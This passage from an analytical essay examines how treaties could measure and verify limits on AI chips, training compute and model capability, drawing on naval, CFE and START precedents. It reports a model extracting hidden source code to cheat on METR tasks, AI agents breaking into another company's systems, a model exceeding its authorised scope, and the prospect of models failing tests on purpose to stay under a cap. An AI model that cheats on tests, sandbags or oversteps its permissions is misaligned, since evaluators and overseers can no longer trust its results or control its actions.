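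The slower connections only slightly reduced the speed of training. If each step in training a model takes eight seconds of arithmetic and two seconds of exchanging results between A100s, it would take eleven seconds on A800s instead of ten. The arithmetic would take the same time, but the exchange would take three seconds because the A800's connection ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the A100's 600. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, US officials believed that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

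In October 2023 the government therefore dropped the connection test and kept the limit of 4,800. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the change covered the A800 and H800, along with chips from Intel and AMD. The government also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The official reason, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was to stop companies from buying a larger number of smaller chips that would be equally powerful when combined.

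The strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, according to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023). A lower band covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92, according to Mondaq.

The density measure narrowed the loophole but did not close it. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.5. If NVIDIA cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below 4,800, but the rule would still cover them because their density would be unchanged. Ten equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,584, which is too low for the rule to apply at any density. A designer can also lower the density by using a larger chip than the task requires. The H20,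 for example, has the same silicon as the H100, with most of its computing power disabled.

Within weeks, reports appeared of three new NVIDIA chips for China. Each was just below a different line:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | The line it avoids | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | density of 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

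Each added threshold gave chip designers another limit to stay just below, but a simpler rule would have left larger gaps. Companies had already complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected this complaint in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but said it had simplified the calculations.

The US government later added memory bandwidth to its chip controls. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with matching memory bandwidth or connection speed, but in July it said it would grant licences for the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, made memory bandwidth part of a general rule. Officials would consider exports to China case by case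 if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They would presume denial if it reached either limit.

This rule limits processing performance and memory bandwidth separately, so a designer cannot exceed one limit by staying further below the other. The limits seem to be based on products already on sale, as the August 2000 limit was. The rule names AMD's MI325X as a chip that qualifies. AMD lists the chip's speed as 1,307 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and its memory bandwidth as 6,000 gigabytes per second.

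To guard against redesign and false figures, the rule also requires the exporter to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. Another condition limits the total TPP of a product sent to China to half the total shipped to American customers. Since every unit of the same product should have the same TPP, this in effect limits the number of chips.

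The government next applied TPP to whole data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to supply controlled chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had said it would not enforce.

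Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. By adding up chips across connected sites, the government addressed the clusters that GAO had complained about in 2000 and that APP still mostly leaves out. A company might still rent 11 million TPP in each of several data centres if they were separate. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a trained one.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

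Analysts convert a stock of chips to H100-equivalents by dividing its total TPP by 15,840, the TPP of one H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 and an MI325X as about 1.32. The unit is easy to calculate, and it works reasonably well for a rough estimate of training capacity because the large chips that AI developers buy do similar arithmetic.

Memory is the most serious omission. NVIDIA's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that treats the two chips as interchangeable under the new data-centre limit. But the H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so when serving one user it would run the 70-billion-parameter model about 43 per cent faster than the H100.

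The effect is larger with the H20. If a treaty capped each side at 12 million TPP and counted every chip, a state could own 757 H100s or 5,067 H20s. Both stocks would have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H20s would have eight times the memory bandwidth. They would run models at least as well as the H100s with any number of users, and up to eight times better with few users per chip. The H20s would take up more space and might cost more, but a government that could afford them would have a strong reason to build them because the formula undervalues them.

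Networking matters mainly for training. In the earlier example, exchanging results took two seconds of a ten-second step. If the chips were in separate buildings with connections a hundred times slower, the exchange would take 200 seconds and the whole step 208. The total in H100-equivalents would be the same in both cases. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips exchange results less often.

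The choice of number format can change a chip's score severalfold. Suppose a chip performs 500 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 8,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is 8,000 by the first figure and 32,000 by the second, so it counts as 0.5 or 2 H100-equivalents. US rules use the highest value, which prevents a manufacturer from hiding a fast format. But that value overstates the chip's usefulness to a developer whose model needs 16-bit numbers. Researchers may also find ways to train with shorter numbers after the parties have signed, which would make such chips more useful with no change to the hardware.

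The share of a chip's peak speed that a developer can use depends on software. The guide to APP acknowledged in 2006 that better software tuning could sometimes double a program's performance. If a developer's software reached 40 per cent of peak speed on an H100 but only 30 per cent on an MI325X, the chips would deliver about the same performance, 396 and 392 teraflops, although the formula rates the MI325X a third higher. An inspector could confirm a chip's peak speed in a laboratory but would learn little about the software its owner will later run on it.

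## Measuring AI models: training compute and capability scores

Limits on chips control how much computing power a state owns, but not what its developers build with it, so a cap on AI models needs another unit. One candidate is training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The other is a capability index, a single score based on a model's results on many tests.

### Thresholds on training compute

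The European Union already uses training compute as a legal threshold. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may still sell the model, but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can also argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold. The Commission can therefore correct for a badly set threshold case by case, which would be harder if exceeding the threshold broke a treaty.

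The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, would turn compute thresholds into bans:

| Computation in one training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
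| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are far below the European one. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The ban would also have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was close to the best available in August 2025.

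The lower limit on further training, or post-training, deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of these models, so no government could withdraw them from use, but it could still stop anyone from changing them much. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would allow further training equal to 0.1 per cent of the original compute. Inspectors would have to add up successive runs on the same model, because otherwise a developer could evade the limit by splitting one long run into many short ones.

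Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspection. A capability score comes too late to prevent a dangerous model from being created unless inspectors test the model during training. The draft lets inspectors examine partly trained models in the monitored band and order a pause.

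Compute is also attractive because it seems to need no weights, since an operation is the same whoever performs it, but the draft still needs a rule for operations on short numbers. It counts training compute as either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. It measures the size of a chip cluster in H100-equivalents, under which an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one.

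The limit on cluster size helps to enforce the limit on total computation, which inspectors could not otherwise observe, by making a secret run above the ban very slow. The largest cluster that a party could keep outside monitored facilities is 16 H100-equivalents. At peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 8-bit numbers they would take half as long. Real training runs are slower because chips seldom work at their peak.

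### What the same compute buys later

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used this relationship:

C = *k* × ln F + *b*

C is a capability score fitted to many tests, F is training compute, and *k* says how much the score rises with more compute. The remaining term, *b*, stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by 0.297 in a year and *k* is 0.168, a developer can reach the same score with less compute by a factor of:

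e^(0.297/0.168) = about 6

A sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability quickly weakens a fixed threshold. The next table shows how long it would take before 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ when the parties signed. The last column gives the time until the threshold reaches 10²² FLOP if the parties instead keep lowering it to hold capability constant.

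| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁵ | Until the ban would have to fall to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from earlier research. The other rows reflect how uncertain the newer estimate is. Ho and colleagues calculated *k* from only twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama series. The oldest family implies a fivefold yearly fall, the next a fourfold fall and the latest a twentyfold fall. The whole range runs from no change to a fiftyfold fall.

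By the same figures, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. This suggests that a little more than half of the yearly progress would have continued under a freeze on compute, though the estimated range runs from a fifth to nine tenths. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to reduce that share.

A training threshold also leaves out computation at run time. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which can improve their results without further training. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before the first such models appeared, would have underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a new record during that year was a reasoning model. These records do not isolate the effect of run-time computation, because developers also train reasoning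 models differently. Progress also seems to have sped up several months before these models appeared, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although the method that detected this acceleration falsely detected one in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

More direct evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Under the standard rules, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum, although its training compute was the same in both cases. The maximum-effort run cost less, about $26,000 against $48,000, so a limit on run-time spending would not have held the score down.

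The draft lets the parties lower a threshold as methods improve. A technical body would test new models and propose changes. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. At a sixfold annual rate of improvement, the ban's threshold would need to fall by more than half every six months to hold capability steady, and either government could refuse a reduction. In less than three years, the ban would also cover runs that 16 H100s could finish in about a week. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so a treaty aimed at a handful of companies would by then regulate ordinary academic research.

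### How the Epoch Capabilities Index infers one score

A cap on capability would avoid this problem if someone could measure capability itself. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-developed attempt, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model *m* on a benchmark, or standard test, *b*:

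expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is its slope, which says how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) show what the slope does:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
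|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the known results. Suppose that model P has taken only test 1, model Q has taken only test 2, and each scored 50 per cent. A third model scored 73 per cent on test 1 and 27 per cent on test 2. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of test 1 and 10 points below that of test 2. Test 2 is therefore 20 points harder, and Q is 20 points more capable than P, although they took different tests.

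This matters because most results are missing. The index grew out of a method developed by Ho and colleagues, who had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The formula fixes only the distances between models, so Epoch AI has to choose a scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If C_S and C_G are the capabilities of those two models before scaling, the published figure is:

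ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_S)/(C_G − C_S)

A cap of 160 would therefore be above GPT-5's score by half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues put the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 1.81 and 2.65, so a model at 3.07 would score exactly 160. If new test results lowered the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.60 and changed nothing else, the same model would score 161.9, so its developer could break a cap of 161 without changing the model.

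Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that scores may move slightly when new results arrive, even for models with no new data, and that it may revisit the anchors. The 2025 estimate for GPT-4 is about 125 when converted to the published scale, while a later table gives 126.2. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the later estimate, which ranges from 120.8 to 130.1.

The best models' scores are also too close together for a sharp limit. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. A cap of 162 would permit the first and forbid the second, although their ranges overlap almost entirely. A treaty could require the whole range to lie below the cap, but a model tested by too few people could then fail because its range was too wide.

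Freezing the data and the list of benchmarks would stop the scores from changing, but only for a while. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because a test that every model passes gives little information about which is better. As models improve, more of their results on the old tests will rise above 90 per cent, so the parties would have to keep adding harder tests, and each addition would change the scores.

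Delegations could also argue about which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty almost doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. Under a cap on capability scores, a delegation whose models were weak at coding would want several coding tests included to keep its own score low.

Epoch AI warns that developers who train for particular benchmarks may make their models look more capable than they are. Under a cap on capability scores, the risk would be that developers make their models fail on purpose to score lower. On WeirdML, a model with a capability score of 150 would only have to drop from 59 to 49 per cent to look like one with a score of 145. On ARC-AGI, it would have to drop from 72 to 48 per cent.

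### The AAI-Index and its zeros

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, instead builds his AAI-Index from ten abilities chosen in advance, among them planning, memory, tool use and coordination with other agents. He scales each ability from 0 to 1 and combines them in a weighted geometric mean. Eight have a weight of 1. Self-revision, which is a system's success in improving itself without human help, has a weight of 1.5, and control of a physical body has a weight of 0.5.

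These weights reflect Chojecki's own judgement of what matters, whereas the ECI derives its weights from the data. Chojecki chose the geometric mean because it penalises lopsided systems. A system that scored 0.9 on everything would have an index of 0.9. If its self-revision score fell to 0.01, the index would drop to about 0.46, and a self-revision score of zero would make the index zero.

That is a sensible way to test a company's claim that its system is generally intelligent. As a cap, it would fail in the same way as the geometric mean of weapons X and Y, which would let a state with no Y own any number of X. Under Chojecki's definitions, systems at the second of his five levels (agents built on language models) have no self-revision, so they would all score zero, however good they were at planning or using tools. A developer could make its most capable model legal by preventing it from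 changing itself and having engineers improve it instead.

Chojecki avoids one such zero by dropping the physical component for software agents. His paper illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so it offers little evidence of how real systems would rank. The ECI has the advantage that anyone can check its predictions against actual results.

### How the rules of a test change the score

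Every index depends on the rules of the tests it combines. ARC Prize tested Astra on its puzzle games with two harnesses, the software and rules under which a model takes a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the visible notes that the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

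| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two harnesses were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. At low reasoning effort, the choice of harness changed the score by about 80 points. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the first harness but by only 3 in the second. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

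OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. Scores from the two are not comparable. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to Sol's 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness.

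The higher figure is the relevant one for a cap, because a government that wanted to use a model would give it the best harness available. But that figure is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone may write a better harness after the inspection, and a model that was legal when inspectors tested it would then exceed the cap without further training. A fixed standard harness would give a stable number but would understate what the owner can get from the model.

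Researchers rarely record such conditions carefully. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21 per cent of the full-text articles on reasoning models specified whether reasoning was switched on. They also show how small handicaps could compound. If nine separate settings each preserved 90 per cent of a model's ability, and their effects were independent, the model would show only 39 per cent of it. This is only an illustration, because real settings interact, as the table for Astra shows.

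Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

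| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The longest time horizon is about 24 times the shortest. Ho and colleagues found a rough conversion between time horizons and their capability score, under which a factor of 24 equals about 0.86 units. GPT-5 scored 0.84 units higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conversion comes from weaker models and may not hold at this level, but one decision about scoring could apparently change a model's score by as much as fourteen months of progress did.

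Under a cap of 24 hours, Sol would be legal by METR's usual rule and illegal by the other two. The usual rule makes sense for a company that wants credit for honest work, but in a treaty it would reward cheating, because a model that cheated on every task would have no measurable time horizon. Finding hidden source code is also a skill that a cap might be meant to limit.

### General scores and dangerous abilities

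A cap on AI models would be meant to limit particular dangers, such as attacks on computer networks, help with biological weapons, or AI systems that speed up AI research. Few people want it to limit a model's ability to write essays or solve puzzles. A general capability score can serve as a proxy for the dangers only if they rise and fall with it.

Different abilities probably do rise together to some extent. The single capability score of Ho and colleagues explained 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 85 per cent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Cyber abilities have also risen along with general ones. According to OpenAI figures listed by the programmer Simon Willison, Sol scored 78.5 per cent on the security test ExploitBench and Astra scored 100. On another security test, ExploitGym, they scored 30.3 and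 42.4 per cent. Astra was ahead on both tests, as it was on the puzzle games, but the size of its lead varied greatly. With the standard harness, its puzzle score was eight times Sol's, while its ExploitGym score was only 1.4 times as high, so a limit on either score would be a very loose limit on the other.

Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Those differences are fairly mild, and the models compared are all meant for general use. Specialised models are a bigger problem. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. If a treaty capped the general score, a government would have a reason to train such models. It could build one system to find software flaws and another to design pathogens, and both might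 stay below a limit that a harmless general assistant would exceed.

A capability score also leaves out what a model tends to do. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports on its launch page for Astra that Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. One test that a company designed for its own product is weak evidence that Astra is safer, but it illustrates why the more capable of two models need not be more dangerous in every respect. A cap on capability would therefore rank them by only part of the risk.

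An alternative is to measure a feared ability directly, as Anthropic did for AI research in September 2026 with its R&D Automation Index. By its figures, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising the work. This measure is much closer to the danger than a score on puzzle games, because a company whose models do its research may advance faster than anyone can revise a threshold. But someone has to decide whether a person or a model led each piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. If a treaty capped the share at 30 per cent, the company could stay under the cap by formally putting people in charge of more projects.

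Outside evaluators are currently only a partial remedy. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

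## Verifying an agreed measure

METR tested Sol on terms that OpenAI set. Rival governments would need to compute each other's scores on terms that neither could change afterwards. They can do this only if an index meets three conditions. Each side must be able to observe every component of the other's forces. The parties must fix the formula and all its weights before anyone applies it. They also need rules for counting doubtful items, such as a tank without an engine.

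A good counting rule can let inspectors classify a weapon without judging how useful it would be in battle. The CFE Treaty, for example, defined a battle tank as an armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. An inspector could apply that definition with a tape measure and a manual.

Many features that matter more in battle are much harder to observe:

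| What the index measures | Easy to observe | Closer to capability, but harder to observe |
|---|---|---|
| A cruiser | Length, gun calibre | Armour, rate of fire, gunnery |
| An army | Tanks in a depot | Training, supply, morale |
| A missile | Length and diameter | Warhead yield and accuracy |
| A stock of AI chips | Number and rated speed | How well the owner's software uses them |
| An AI model | The chips that trained it | What it can do with the best harness |

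If negotiators can't observe a feature of a weapon, they can measure a visible one instead. Kent, for example, suggested using a missile's volume in place of its yield. But volume doesn't indicate accuracy, which matters more than yield against silos. An index that a rival can check will therefore usually measure strength less well than the one a general staff keeps for its own use.

### How errors add up

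Suppose a score is the product of two components, like the General Board's displacement times age factor, and an inspector's estimate of each may be wrong by 10 per cent. If both estimates are 10 per cent too high, the total is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times its true value, or 21 per cent too high. If both are 10 per cent too low, the total is 19 per cent too low. Independent errors will often partly cancel, and statisticians combine them like this:

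√(10² + 10²) = about 14 per cent

Here 10 and 14 per cent are standard errors, so about two thirds of estimates would fall within that distance of the truth.

The exponents in a formula determine how much a mistake in each input changes the score. In counter-military potential, a 10 per cent mistake about a warhead's yield changes the score by about 7 per cent, while the same mistake about the aiming error, which the formula squares, changes it by about 20 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, the standard error of the score is about 21 per cent, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about the aiming error, which is harder to observe than the yield.

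An error of 14 per cent is serious for a party near its cap. The next table shows how often a single inspection would lead to an accusation under a cap of 100 points, depending on the trigger, the reading needed for an accusation. The higher trigger, 128, allows for two standard errors.

| True score | Accusation if the reading exceeds 100 | Accusation if the reading exceeds 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4% | under 1% |
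| 95 | 35% | 1% |
| 110 | 74% | 12% |
| 120 | 88% | 31% |
| 130 | 95% | 54% |

With the strict trigger, an honest party at 95 points would face a false accusation about one time in three. The generous trigger protects it, but a party 20 per cent over the cap would then go undetected more than two times in three. A cautious government could keep its true score below 100/1.21, or about 83 points, so that even two high estimates would not put it over, but it would give up about a sixth of what the treaty allowed.

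Inspectors can reduce independent errors by repeating the measurement, since the average of four estimates has half the error of one. Adding the scores of many weapons also reduces the relative error. If an inspector scores 100 similar tanks separately, with an independent error of 10 per cent on each, the total is uncertain by only 1 per cent. Neither method helps if all the errors are in the same direction, as they probably will be if the figures come from the owner of the weapons, who wants a low score.

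### Tonnage on trust

Under the interwar Washington and London naval treaties, governments told one another the standard displacement and main dimensions of new warships. No foreign officer had a right to inspect the ships, so navies relied on the figures each government reported.

Outsiders could learn little about a ship's standard displacement by watching it in harbour, because that measure left out fuel. A cruiser 180 metres long and 20 metres wide, whose outline at the waterline fills 70 per cent of that rectangle, displaces about 258 more tonnes of water for every 10 centimetres deeper it sits. Adding 1,500 tonnes of undeclared armour would therefore lower it by about 58 centimetres, and 1,500 tonnes of fuel would have the same effect.

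Several navies built cruisers well above their declared weight. Reference works differ by a few hundred tons on some of these ships, but the pattern is clear:

| Ship | Navy | Declared standard tons | Actual standard tons, approximately | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* | Japan | 10,000 | 10,900 | 9% |
| *Zara* | Italy | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
| *Mogami*, after later strengthening | Japan | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% |
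| *Admiral Hipper* | Germany | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |

The excess wasn't always deliberate. Designers had to estimate the weight of thousands of parts before construction began, and some of the extra weight in *Myōkō* came from poor control during construction. But *Admiral Hipper*, at 14,000 tons, was too far over the limit for the excess to be accidental. The four ships of the *Zara* class together exceeded their limit by about 6,000 tons, more than half the weight of another heavy cruiser.

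American designers made the opposite mistake. They were so anxious to stay within 10,000 tons that *Pensacola* came out at about 9,100, leaving unused 900 permitted tons that could have gone into armour and machinery. Uncertainty about weight thus put honest navies at a disadvantage, even though nobody inspected them.

Discovering a violation depended on luck. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* stopped at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion of aviation fuel, and the British learned that it was far above the limit, more than four years after it had entered service.

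### Counting equipment under the CFE Treaty

The negotiators of the CFE Treaty chose to limit equipment that inspectors could count. Every year, each state gave the others a list of its tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters by unit and location. A protocol named the models in each class and included photographs, so that inspectors could tell an armoured personnel carrier from an ambulance on the same chassis.

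Inspectors then compared the lists with what they found. A team of up to nine people gave at least 36 hours' notice before arriving in a country, and named the site it wanted to see only after it arrived. It could spend up to 48 hours at that site and enter any building with a door more than two metres wide. A tank cannot pass through a narrower door, so the host could keep offices and filing cabinets closed without weakening the inspection.

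The most serious early dispute was over what to count. After the signing, the Soviet Union assigned three army divisions to coastal defence under its navy and claimed that their weapons fell outside the limits. Other governments accepted the number of tanks but rejected the claim that these divisions were exempt. Moscow gave way in June 1991 and agreed to reduce its other forces to compensate. Before the signing, it had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals. This was legal because the treaty's area ended there, and no inspection inside the area could have measured the effect.

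### Exhibitions, inspections and conversions under START

Missiles were harder to verify because much of what mattered was inside them. START I limited total throw-weight, one of the components of Kent's weapon station. Each side checked the other's figures with telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends back by radio during a test flight. Learning a missile's throw-weight had once required espionage, but the parties agreed to exchange recordings of these signals and, with few exceptions, not to encrypt them.

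Exhibitions reduced the number of missiles and bombers that inspectors had to measure. A government displayed one missile or bomber of each type, inspectors recorded its dimensions and distinguishing features, and both sides then used those figures for all others of that type. Under New START, each missile and bomber also carried its own identification number.

To count the warheads on a missile under New START, inspectors chose one deployed missile at a base, and the host opened its front end. Covers hid the shape of the warheads but not their number. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they made more than 300 before inspections stopped in 2020. Inspectors didn't have to look at every missile, because a government that cheated on many would have run a high risk of having one of those chosen.

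Conversions caused more trouble. By February 2018 the United States had removed 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers from its total after conversions meant to make them unable to use nuclear weapons. It declared 800 launchers, the maximum the treaty allowed. With those 97 included, the total would have been 897. Russia objected that it could not confirm that the conversions had worked. The United States maintained that they met the treaty's terms, and the two governments never fully settled the matter.

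Everyone could count the 97 items, but they disagreed about whether the items could be converted back to their original use. The same dispute could arise under a treaty on AI chips if the maker of a processor like the H20 says it has permanently disabled part of the chip's computing power.

### Declaring chips and watching data centres

Chips suit a CFE-style data exchange in some ways. Each state could declare the type, number and location of its AI chips, and inspectors could visit a sample of sites and check serial numbers. Scher and colleagues would begin by finding the chips that already exist. Their draft combines sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

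A small error in counting a large stock can hide enough chips to break the treaty. Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors account for 98 per cent of them. At half of their peak speed, the 2,000 missing chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. By contrast, an estimate of an army's tanks with a 2 per cent error would be excellent, and 2,000 extra tanks spread over a continent would seldom decide a war.

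Power monitoring works best on large sites. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide, but 16 H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts. Inspectors would depend on records and informants for quantities of chips near the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters.

Knowing where chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examine this problem in detail. They note that states cannot reliably learn what computations another state is running without its cooperation. They therefore concentrate on methods in which the state under inspection helps to prove its compliance. Their estimates for several kinds of agreement are:

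| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

Before an agreed measure could be verified in data centres, governments would have to install special-purpose verification hardware there. They would also need a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where software could examine one side's secret records and give the other side only the answer. Harack and colleagues think this is possible within a few years without speculative advances in technology.

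They tried to make their conclusions hold under bad conditions, and adopted four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work.

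A plan that works under all four should also work in easier conditions, which is a strength. The estimate of a few years is less secure because it depends on governments making a serious effort, and none has yet begun the work on the necessary scale.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, while Harack and colleagues, who include Scher, rate rules on data-centre computation as currently unverifiable. Their different approaches to secrecy help explain the disagreement. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information, and consider this acceptable if it helps avoid a catastrophe. Harack and colleagues looked for methods that a military could accept without exposing its secrets. Whether an agreement can be verified today therefore depends partly on how much governments fear a catastrophe.

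### From a limit on chips to a limit on training

Inspectors can enforce the draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP partly by counting chips. In practice a developer might get half of peak speed from the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored. With 16-bit numbers they would then deliver:

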